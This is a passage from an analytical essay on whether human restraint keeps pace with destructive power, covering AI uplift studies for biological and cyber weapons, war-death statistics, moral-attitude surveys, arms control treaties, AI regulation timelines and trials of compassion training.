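The figure of about 5 per cent is not the share of beginners who could make a virus on their own. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory, materials and DNA fragments, and by having participants do each task separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. But participants also couldn't study at home, work in teams or continue after eight weeks, which made success harder. A determined group would have more time and might include someone with training.

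The models are also out of date, since most participants mainly used ones from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. A trial with later models, or with people more practised in using them, could find a larger effect.

Beginners may not be the most important group. If a beginner's chance of being able to make a dangerous virus rose from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent, the same 1.4-fold increase as in the trial's estimate, a million beginners would include 400 more capable people. If AI also raised the chance for trained biologists from 50 to 60 per cent, 30,000 biologists would include 3,000 more. Biologists may be less likely than other people to want a plague, and their employers can screen them, but a trial of beginners does not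 measure how much AI helps biologists.

AI developers also distinguish between the spread of destructive power and its strength. OpenAI's safety rules set one threshold for models that could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, and a higher threshold for models that could help an expert develop a new one. The first is mainly about spread, and the second is also about strength. A model could therefore give a novice little help and still increase the greatest harm that a well-equipped state laboratory could cause.

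The trial is good evidence against the claim that by mid-2025 a chatbot could turn almost anyone into a virologist. Forecasters expected both groups to do much better than they did, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts. The means of biological harm are probably spreading, but the evidence that AI has caused a sudden jump is weak. It is harder to say how much more powerful those means are becoming, because that depends on what experts can do.

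### Attacks made of software

A cyberattack requires no uranium or laboratory, and copying a program that breaks into computers costs almost nothing. If an AI model can carry out the attack by itself, the person using it may not need hacking skills either. The ability to carry out cyberattacks should therefore spread faster than the ability to make biological weapons, because AI can give instructions for making a weapon but someone still has to handle the cells.

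The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. A complete attack on one of its ranges takes 32 steps. Long chains like this can make progress look sudden, because a modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. If a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and can't retry, it completes all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes them 19 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent.

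However, a simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended one. Its designers make sure that a route through it exists, and there may be nobody watching for intruders. If real defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step and shut the attacker out as soon as they did, the model that finished 72 per cent of the time would finish only 14 per cent of the time. Real defenders may notice more or less, and a skilled attacker would try to avoid detection, so we can't infer from success on a range how often an attack on a particular bank would work.

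But an attacker can try many networks instead of one particular bank. With a 14 per cent chance against each network, someone who tries ten has about a 78 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Many small organisations also have nobody monitoring their networks. Range results may therefore exaggerate the danger to the best-protected targets but still be a fair guide to the danger to everyone else.

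In September 2026, OpenAI rated one of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model its highest rating. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what the model can do, and is weak evidence of how many people can use it that way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. Those controls stop working if the company publishes the model for anyone to download or somebody steals it. In Clancy's terms, the important figure is the delay between the first large company getting a capability and small groups getting it.

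A cyberattack by itself can probably still do far less harm than a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Attackers can steal money, close hospitals and cut off electricity, but most of what they damage can recover. The worst cases are those where a cyberattack sets off something else, as in the attack on nuclear command systems that Clarke and Whittlestone describe. Cyber weapons seem to be the clearest case of spreading power, but also the least likely of the three to destroy a civilisation by themselves.

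### Can defenders keep up?

The spread of the means to attack would matter less if protection improved at the same rate. AI can help both attackers and defenders, but it speeds up some parts of their work much more than others. It might help scientists design a vaccine faster without shortening the trials, manufacture or approval that follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on one Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the results of its final trial. One possible reason is a rule that requires at least 15 days' public notice. If infections double every week, a four-week delay means sixteen times as many. Attackers have slow steps too, as the beginners in the trial discovered, but they don't need safety testing or regulatory approval.

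Screening DNA orders can stop an attack earlier. The researchers gave the trial participants their DNA, but most people who wanted to make a virus would have to order it. Companies that make DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and find out who the customer is. This protects everyone at low cost, and it works even if AI has given the customer all the knowledge they need. But a customer refused by nine companies can still buy from a less careful tenth, so screening works best as a legal duty that covers every supplier, including those that sell machines for making DNA.

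Software offers defenders their best opportunity. The owner of a program can use AI to search it for flaws before outsiders have access to it. If both sides use equally good tools, the owner can find and fix many of the flaws that an attacker would have found. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and people still do that at human speed.

Suppose a company needs 30 days to find and repair a flaw, and its customers need another 60 to install the repair. If attackers need 100 days to discover and exploit the flaw, the customers are safe with ten days to spare. AI then cuts the company's work to one day and the attackers' to five. The repair is ready four days before the attack, but the customers still take 60 days to install it and are exposed for 56 of them. They are worse off because AI sped up the attackers and the company but not the installation. Automatic updates would solve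 this problem for phones, but they are much harder to use for hospital scanners or power stations, where an untested repair could itself cause an accident.

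## Has humanity become better at restraint?

Dangerous tools are less of a threat if the people who have them are less willing to use them, or if somebody can stop those people. To find out whether either has happened, researchers have counted war deaths, asked people what they value, searched old books for moral words and tracked what happened to arms treaties. Some of this evidence is about motives and some is about institutions, which can restrain people whatever their motives are.

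Violence in Europe has fallen sharply since about 1450. According to *Moral progress*, a review of recent philosophical work, Buchanan and Powell think this happened largely because states became better at keeping the peace, not because people lost the urge to kill each other. If so, the falling murder rate is good evidence that institutions have become stronger, but very little evidence that people have become kinder.

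### Pinker's long decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence of nearly every kind has declined. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) gives some of the evidence. Murder rates in Europe fell at least thirty-five-fold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Western countries stopped using torture as a punishment, and governments everywhere abolished slavery. The great powers have not fought one another since the Korean War ended in 1953.

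His figures for war, which combine civil wars with wars between states, fall steeply after 1945. The last row brings them up to date:

| Period | War deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Second World War | almost 300 |
| Korean War | almost 30 |
| Vietnam War | low teens |
| 1970s and 1980s | under 10 |
| Early twenty-first century | under 1 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 |

The 2025 rate is based on Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the latest release of a long-running count of armed conflicts. It puts deaths in the Russia-Ukraine war at 94,700, about 62 per cent of the year's battle deaths worldwide. The rate has risen well above the level Pinker reported but is still about a sixteenth of the rate during the Korean War.

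Other Uppsala figures for 2025 are more alarming. States took part in 65 armed conflicts, the most since records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Uppsala University puts the year's deaths at about 244,600, including those from massacres of civilians and fighting between non-state groups. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same programme but gives more than 255,000. But deaths in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels fell to their lowest since 2013.

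Michael Spagat, reviewing a book by one of Pinker's critics, notes that Pinker describes a jagged and reversible decline in violence, mostly since 1945. A bad year therefore doesn't refute him. Pinker doesn't think human nature has improved. He compares violent motives to a fear of snakes, which lies dormant in someone who never meets one. In his view, governments, trade and international organisations have removed many of the occasions for violence. His book is therefore mainly a case for better institutions, and violence could return if they failed. Pinker says that only time will tell whether the decline of war is lasting or a fluke.

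### Why a long peace proves so little

Most wars are small, and a very few are enormous. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The smallest had 1,000 battle deaths and the largest, the Second World War, had over 16 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, their sizes fit a *power law*, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to

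*x*^(−*α*)

with *α* at about 1.53. This means that of the wars that pass any given size, about 30 per cent go on to pass ten times that size. Starting from 10,000 deaths, about 30 per cent of wars would pass 100,000, 9 per cent would pass a million and nearly 3 per cent would pass ten million.

Human heights are not distributed this way. Clauset calculates that if they were, and Americans had the same average height as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured them one by one could go a long time without meeting a giant and conclude that giants had died out.

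He used simulation to test whether the long peace after 1945 could be due to luck. He kept the dates on which wars began but drew the size of each at random from the historical record, so the simulated world had no trend towards peace. Ten large wars, meaning those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. The post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before he could rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. In the simulated world, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

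A change in risk is hardest to detect for the largest wars. If a world war came once a century on average, we would need about 300 years without one before the chance of so long a gap fell to 5 per cent. If diplomats halved the risk tomorrow, nobody now alive would see the change in the statistics. Clauset says only that efforts to prevent war have not yet changed the numbers enough for anyone to tell, and that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. He hasn't shown that those efforts have failed.

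Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar result with 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. They find no trend in the timing of large wars over the last five centuries. They also estimate that the true average number of deaths per conflict is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the record is too short to include enough of the worst events. For example, if 99 in every hundred wars killed 10,000 people and the other one killed 100 million, the true average would be about a million. But a historian with records of fifty wars would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none of the largest wars, and would then put the average at 10,000.

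### Deaths, or deaths per person?

Much of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by the world's population. Pinker does, and because the population has grown several times over in two hundred years, the division alone will usually produce a decline. Clauset objects that this method assumes we should expect more deaths in a war in Yemen if Canada's population grows. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight has a similar effect. If the number of countries grew from 40 to 190, the number of pairs would grow from 780 to 17,955, and wars per pair would fall by a factor of 23 even if the number of wars stayed the same.

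Both ways of counting are legitimate. Deaths per person measure how likely someone is to die in a war, while the number of wars is a better guide to whether governments have become more reluctant to start them.

On that second question, the evidence against Pinker is strong. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined it in *Only the Dead*, the book Spagat was reviewing. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he reports that, excluding the two world wars, the median rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. In a post on Zeringue's book blog (2019), he called that fall real but "the exception rather than the rule".

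Spagat accepts Braumoeller's claim that countries have not steadily started fewer conflicts, but is much less convinced that wars are as deadly as ever. Braumoeller could not show that the sizes of wars followed different patterns before and after 1945, and then treated the patterns as identical. With so few large wars, a test can easily miss a real difference.

Several newer studies do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that a shift towards less deadly wars most likely happened in 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also identifies a change around 1950, along with others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. But according to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, another study found the 1950 shift only when it measured deaths relative to world population.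 Wars in general have probably become less deadly since the mid-twentieth century, but it is still unknown whether the very worst wars, which are the ones that matter for existential risk, have become less likely.

Between 1823 and 2003, armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs. If wars killed about as many people at the end of that period as at the beginning, governments must have been using a much smaller share of the harm they could do. The growth claim compares restraint with power, so a flat record of deaths is more encouraging than it seems. It offers little reassurance about the future, though, because the record contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

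### Are people any kinder?

Most people think morals are getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said people were becoming less moral. The proportion who saw a decline stayed about the same throughout the period. The pattern was similar in 59 other countries.

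Between 1965 and 2020, more than four million Americans answered 107 survey questions about how people were behaving at the time, such as whether strangers had treated them with respect or whether they had let somebody go ahead of them in a queue. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers, whereas decades of moral decline should have made the answers worse. In laboratory games that reward selfishness, people cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956.

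Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present seems worse than the past. As they expected, respondents thought the people they knew personally had improved over 15 years. Respondents also thought the general decline had begun around the time they were born.

The year explains less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in individual answers, which rules out a collapse but not a moderate change. If the share of people answering yes to a question rose steadily from 45 to 55 per cent over the whole period, the year would still explain only about 0.3 per cent of the variation.

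The study is a good reason to distrust arguments based on a feeling that people used to be better. But it doesn't refute the growth claim, which is true as long as wisdom grows more slowly than power. If everyday kindness has stayed the same for fifty years while weapons and software improved, the gap has widened. The surveys also measure how people treat neighbours and strangers in a queue. We can infer little from that about how a general would treat a foreign city, and nothing about the few people who might want to release a plague.

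Values have changed more than manners. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries. They found that *emancipative values*, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group, became more common in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. *Cultures and Persons* reports another analysis of these values, by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which found that they increased in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in those with knowledge economies.

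As a result, countries now disagree more. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did. Across all the countries, disagreement over whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled.

These answers measure tolerance, which is only one part of moral motivation, since someone can approve of divorce and still want to bomb another country. The divergence between countries may matter more than the average, because rival governments have to agree on rules for dangerous technology, and their citizens have moved further apart on several of the questions they care about most. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties despite deep disagreements.

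### Is the circle of concern widening?

Many philosophers hold that people's moral concern has spread from family and tribe to nation and then to all humanity. Surveys don't go back far enough to test this, so researchers have turned to old books, with contradictory results.

*On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) counted words in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in French, Spanish, German, Italian, and American and British English. Jetter took the share of words about care and fairness, which can apply to anyone, and subtracted the share about loyalty and authority, which belong to particular groups. This difference fell substantially in every language, though it recovered somewhat in most of them in the late twentieth century. The abstract of the published version (Jetter, 2025) reports the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew.

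*Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) found the opposite. The study used a program that positions each word according to the words that appear around it, so that words used in similar ways end up close together. From the 1830s to the 1990s, words for people, animals and places moved closer to words like "compassion" and further from words like "indifference". The change was modest overall but larger for marginalised people, such as beggars and the unemployed. By the end of the period, writers used the language of concern about them as much as about allies and colleagues.

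Both results could be true. Jetter measured how often authors use moral words, and Leach and colleagues measured which people authors apply them to. If authors began writing about compassion half as often but extended it to twice as many kinds of people, the first measure would fall and the second would rise. The second seems more relevant to whether the circle of moral concern has widened. But Leach and colleagues studied only English, and both methods depend on what people chose to publish, which can differ from how their society treats foreigners.

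Neither study measures concern for people not yet born, which is the concern that existential risk most calls for. *The narrowing circle*, an online discussion of an essay by the writer Gwern, suggests that the circle has shrunk in one direction, since people once showed far more respect for their ancestors. Gwern thinks it would be shaky to claim either that concern for descendants has grown or that it has shrunk.

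### The arms control record

Governments' use of their most destructive weapons is a more direct test of restraint than any survey. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains only part of this. Argentina had no nuclear weapons when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain, which did, fought the war without using them. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used nuclear weapons to avoid that outcome. Luck also played a part, as the near misses show. We can't tell luck from judgement using this record alone, because two states that came within minutes of war would have the same record as two that never considered it.

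Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than experts feared. In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The scarcity of bomb material helped, but several countries that could have made it chose not to build weapons, partly because of alliances, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kennedy made his forecast partly to win support for arms control, so it may have proved wrong because the warning worked. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, which shows that a determined government can still withdraw and build nuclear weapons.

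Two other treaties ban whole classes of weapon, and comparing them offers a rough test of whether inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying the last of the stockpiles that its members had declared.

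The chemical weapons ban was imperfect even with inspectors. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. Inspection alone also doesn't explain the treaties' different results, because chemical stockpiles are easier to find than a laboratory that could be making either vaccines or weapons. Still, the Soviet leaders who signed the biological weapons ban knew what they were doing, but they had bad motives and the treaty gave nobody the power to catch them.

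The limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals have fared worst. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's forces. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It was the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The system of limits and inspections had taken decades to negotiate, and it was gone about six years after inspections stopped. Stockpiles are still far below their peak, however, so the results of earlier restraint have partly outlasted the agreements.

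### Why laws lag behind

Regulators of new technology face the *pacing problem*, in which a technology changes faster than the rules for it. Clarke and Whittlestone give several reasons. Companies know more about their products than governments do, and can pay more for people who understand them. Firms that profit from the present rules lobby to keep them. Another reason is the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time people know, changing it is slow and expensive. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this with New York in the late nineteenth century, where unregulated power lines killed a number of people.

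The European Union's AI Act is a good example. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it had no rules specific to general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for the systems behind it. The Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that legislators have postponed them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

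The White House accord of 29 September 2026 took weeks to arrange, while Europe took over three years to produce duties that it can enforce with fines. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his plan for pacing AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so, like the companies' own pauses this year, it will last only as long as the signatories want it to.

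### Hours of work against months of lawmaking

The speed of AI progress seems easy to compare with these dates. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic has also given a doubling time of about four months.

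At that rate, the length of task a model can do would double four times in the sixteen months between August 2026 and December 2027. If a model can now do a task of one working day, a later model could do a task of sixteen working days before the postponed duties begin. This is an extrapolation, and METR warns that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours.

We can't calculate how many times faster AI is moving than the law, because the time horizon is measured in hours of human work and the delay in months. To turn them into a ratio, we would need to know how much restraint a month of lawmaking produces. Counting laws doesn't help, because Europe went from no AI Act to one in 2024, which would be an infinite rate of growth. Hours of work don't measure danger either, since a model that can do three weeks of bookkeeping is less of a threat than one that can do a day of skilled hacking.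 Most of the postponed duties concern unfair or unsafe uses of AI in ordinary life, while the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

Each new model replaces the last, but one well-written law can cover many generations of models. A rule that names a particular technique may be obsolete within a year, while a requirement that outsiders test every powerful model before its release would still work after ten doublings, as long as the testers could recognise a dangerous model.

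## Can moral development work fast enough and reach enough people?

Even a well-written rule needs people who want to keep it, and those who put moral development first hope to increase the number of such people. They need to show not only that people can become kinder but also that the change can reach those who would otherwise do the harm, be large enough to alter what they do, and come before the weapons.

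### How many people would have to change?

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much against "easy nukes" and similar weapons. If one person could devastate civilisation, then no one willing to do so could remain, and dissuading 99 of 100 would-be attackers would not be enough. With nuclear bombs, it might take several hundred attackers, each destroying a city, but he calls that "still a very low bar".

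He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next one will be. If a weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the actual figure may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is just as uncertain.

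Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed lies between the residual's new size and its old one. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers. If devastation takes 700 of them, removing 500 prevents it. If it takes 20, the remaining 500 are more than enough, and if it takes 5,000, civilisation was already safe. On a scale of tenfold steps, halving covers log₁₀(2), or about 0.30 of a step. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across six steps, from one attacker to a million, the chance that halving makes the difference is 0.30/6, or 5 per cent. Across three steps, it is 10 per cent. These results match Bostrom's range, though he doesn't set out this calculation.

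His other figures make the task look harder. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment, which would mean about 8,000 people worldwide. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. If all 8,000 got the weapon and each used it once, on different victims, each use would have to kill an average of about 150,000 people to reach that threshold.

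| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed for devastation | Cut in the residual needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | just over 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | just over 98.5% |
| 100 million | 12 | about 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 2 | about 99.99% |
| Everyone | 1 | 100% |

Halving the residual to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any row. A treatment that worked perfectly but missed a random tenth of humanity would leave 800 attackers, which is few enough to prevent devastation only in the first row. In that row, 8,000 attackers could kill everyone and 4,000 would leave about four billion people alive, but Bostrom's definition counts both outcomes as devastation.

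Now suppose that one attack is enough and that, as in the earlier example, each person with the weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If a thousand people have it, halving each person's chance cuts the yearly risk by half, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. If a million have it, the risk falls from 63 to 39 per cent. If ten million have it, the risk falls only from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent, and the average wait for the first attack grows from about five weeks to ten. Moral improvement therefore reduces the yearly risk by the largest proportion when few people have the weapon.

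### Becoming twice as generous

In cases like "worse global warming", ordinary people cause the disaster together. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, which fits with how little most people give to global charities. But he adds that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

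Suppose people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This would prevent the disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 per cent. If it saved 5 per cent, half the world would still take it.

A law could achieve more with the same people. If the action saves 5 per cent of income and the fine for it is 6 per cent, even a selfish person has a reason to stop, provided the police catch nearly everyone. Someone who wouldn't give up 2 per cent alone might also vote for a law that makes everyone give it up, because the sacrifice would then achieve something. In a note citing Persson and Savulescu, Bostrom acknowledges that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger governance. This is probably the best argument for trying to improve the morals of whole populations,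 but it works only if enough governments pass the law.

### Where a few people decide

Bostrom is more hopeful where only a few states could do the harm. He suggests that the "safe first strike" case would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. If each of two leaders has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a crisis, halving both chances cuts the risk of war from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent, without the need to find 8,000 unknown people.

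But each side has to know that the other has changed. If one president becomes peaceful but the rival doesn't believe it, the rival still has a reason to strike first. Finland and Sweden have never fought each other as independent states, and a new government can't build a record like that in its first year. Wright's "organic transparency" is meant to help, though it also takes time.

Laboratory staff are another small group whose conduct matters. A dangerous new technique in biology might at first need special equipment and training, so for several years only the staff of one type of laboratory could misuse it. Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants could noticeably reduce the risk during those years and give governments time to prepare other protections. Such checks have become more important since 2001, when somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The FBI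 concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the present checks. A dangerous applicant can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks focus on samples of germs even though information and techniques matter more and more. Screening is much faster than moral development because it selects people without improving them. A laboratory can reject an applicant in a week, which is hardly enough time to reform one.

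### Where would-be destroyers come from

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that who belongs to the apocalyptic residual can change. He asks which experiences turn someone into a person who would destroy civilisation, and he thinks totalitarianism is an important part of the answer, both through its ideologies and through what its regimes do to their victims. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

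Ćirković's remedy is to deradicalise such people and limit the influence of totalitarian movements. He accepts that the residual may never reach zero but argues that shrinking it would give us more time. He also thinks that even the easiest weapons would probably need a minimum number of people working together. If so, shrinking the residual would help much more than Bostrom's estimate suggests. Suppose an attack takes five people who meet by chance. Halving the residual would cut the number of possible groups of five to about a thirty-second of what it was. The internet weakens this argument, because people with rare interests no longer have to meet by chance.

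He also warns that mass surveillance could radicalise more people. Suppose it triples the number who attempt an attack. If the police stop nine attempts in ten, successful attacks still fall by 70 per cent, but if they stop only half, successful attacks rise by 50 per cent.

This is a serious objection to judging surveillance only by how many plots it stops. But Ćirković's main example comes from a novel, and he gives no figures for how many would-be destroyers totalitarianism produces or how often deradicalisation works. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited its members in a prosperous democracy. Ćirković could answer that the cult's own ideology was totalitarian, but then reforming governments wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack.

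### What meditation and compassion courses achieve

Researchers have tested several ways of making ordinary people kinder. They usually report the difference between a trained and an untrained group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the difference is 0.5 standard deviations, the average trained person scores higher than about 69 per cent of untrained people.

Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, begin with a saying attributed to the Dalai Lama, that violence would end within a generation if every eight-year-old learned to meditate. They reviewed 22 randomised trials with 1,685 healthy adults. Across the 16 trials that reported enough data to combine, the overall effect was a correlation of 0.26, or roughly half a standard deviation. Compassion and empathy rose, but meditation had no clear effect on prejudice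 or on aggression, the outcome most relevant to the saying.

Kreplin and colleagues also rated 61 per cent of the trials as weak and none as strong. Compassion clearly increased only when one of a study's authors taught the course, which suggests that the teacher's enthusiasm, or the participants' wish to please the teacher, accounts for some of the effect. Kreplin and colleagues also report that compassion increased compared with people on a waiting list, but not compared with people who did some other activity. This is weaker evidence against the courses than it seems, because the estimated effect was almost the same in both comparisons (0.36 and 0.37), but the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

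A 2020 meta-analysis, *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, is more favourable. It combined 29 results from 3,100 people and found an average effect of 0.43 on behaviour. Unlike Kreplin and colleagues' analysis, it found that training reliably reduced prejudice. Training also reduced retaliation and made people more likely to help someone in distress, but it did not reliably make them more generous. The reliable estimates came from tests given immediately after a single session, so they are weak evidence about behaviour a month later. *Effectiveness of mindfulness-based interventions on empathy* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 studies of healthy people and found a similar effect of 0.37 on empathy.

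A trial in four Chinese secondary schools provides better evidence on how long the effect lasts. Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, randomly assigned 34 classes, with 876 students, to eight weekly lessons in either compassion or relaxation. The compassion lessons started with kindness to oneself, then extended it to familiar people and finally to strangers, and included perspective-taking and moral dilemmas. The measure of moral development combined helpful behaviour, moral reasoning and how important morality was to the students' view of themselves.

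Students in the compassion classes improved more than those in the relaxation classes, by 0.44 standard deviations at the end of the course, 0.38 three months later and 0.28 after a year. The one-year difference is about 2.6 points on a scale where the students started at about 64. If the advantage kept shrinking by the same proportion each year, about a tenth of the end-of-course advantage would remain after five years. It may level off instead, and Sun suggests testing refresher sessions.

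A lasting effect from about six hours of lessons is impressive, but Sun created the measure for this study, and it relied on the students' own answers. About 40 per cent of the students had dropped out by the final test. When Sun assumed that the missing students had done much worse than similar students who stayed, the advantage fell to 1.7 points.

Teaching everyone might be the easier part. A full-time teacher who taught 20 classes in each eight-week round could complete five rounds, or 100 classes, in a 40-week school year. With about 26 students per class, half a million teachers could reach all of the world's 1.3 billion adolescents in a year. But courses often work less well on a large scale. Sun cites a British trial of mindfulness lessons with 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, which found no advantage over normal school provision after a year. That trial measured mental health, not moral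 behaviour, so it is a reason for caution about large programmes but doesn't directly test this one.

### Liking a rival and understanding one

Compassion training may help people feel closer even to those they dislike. *Getting closer*, a 2023 trial, analysed data from 107 participants who learned compassion, Italian, or a technique for reinterpreting upsetting events. Those who learned compassion felt closer to others afterwards, and the effect was about the same for a disliked person as for a neutral one. The other two groups felt less close to others than before. This is encouraging, although feeling closer to a disliked person is very different from trusting a hostile government.

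Wright wants people to understand their rivals, a skill called cognitive empathy, which isn't the same as liking them. Another trial from 2023, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, compared mindfulness exercises with sessions in which pairs of people shared their feelings, both taught through an app. Compassion for others increased by between 0.24 and 0.35, and compassion for oneself slightly more. But neither practice improved participants' ability to work out what somebody else was thinking, as the researchers had expected, because neither course trained that skill. Cognitive empathy may therefore need a different exercise from the mindfulness that Wright has mostly relied on.

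In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) studied a nine-month course that trained people's attention, compassion and ability to take another person's perspective, with three months for each. Each part began with a three-day silent retreat and continued with weekly two-hour classes and daily practice, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. The three kinds of training had different effects on altruistic behaviour, behaviour that follows social norms and people's descriptions of their own helpfulness. A course can therefore improve one part of moral motivation and leave another unchanged. Few presidents would have time for a course this long.

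### The trouble with oxytocin

Oxytocin, one of Persson and Savulescu's candidate treatments, owes much of its reputation to an experiment in which people who inhaled it trusted a stranger with more money. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review found that six studies had failed to reproduce the result. The experiment's senior author then helped plan a large repeat, and in 2020 the team reported that they could no longer endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

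Oxytocin's effect on trust also failed to replicate in a different test, in which participants put confidential information in an envelope and researchers noted how securely they closed it. An early study had found a very large effect. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated the study twice and found no significant effect. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

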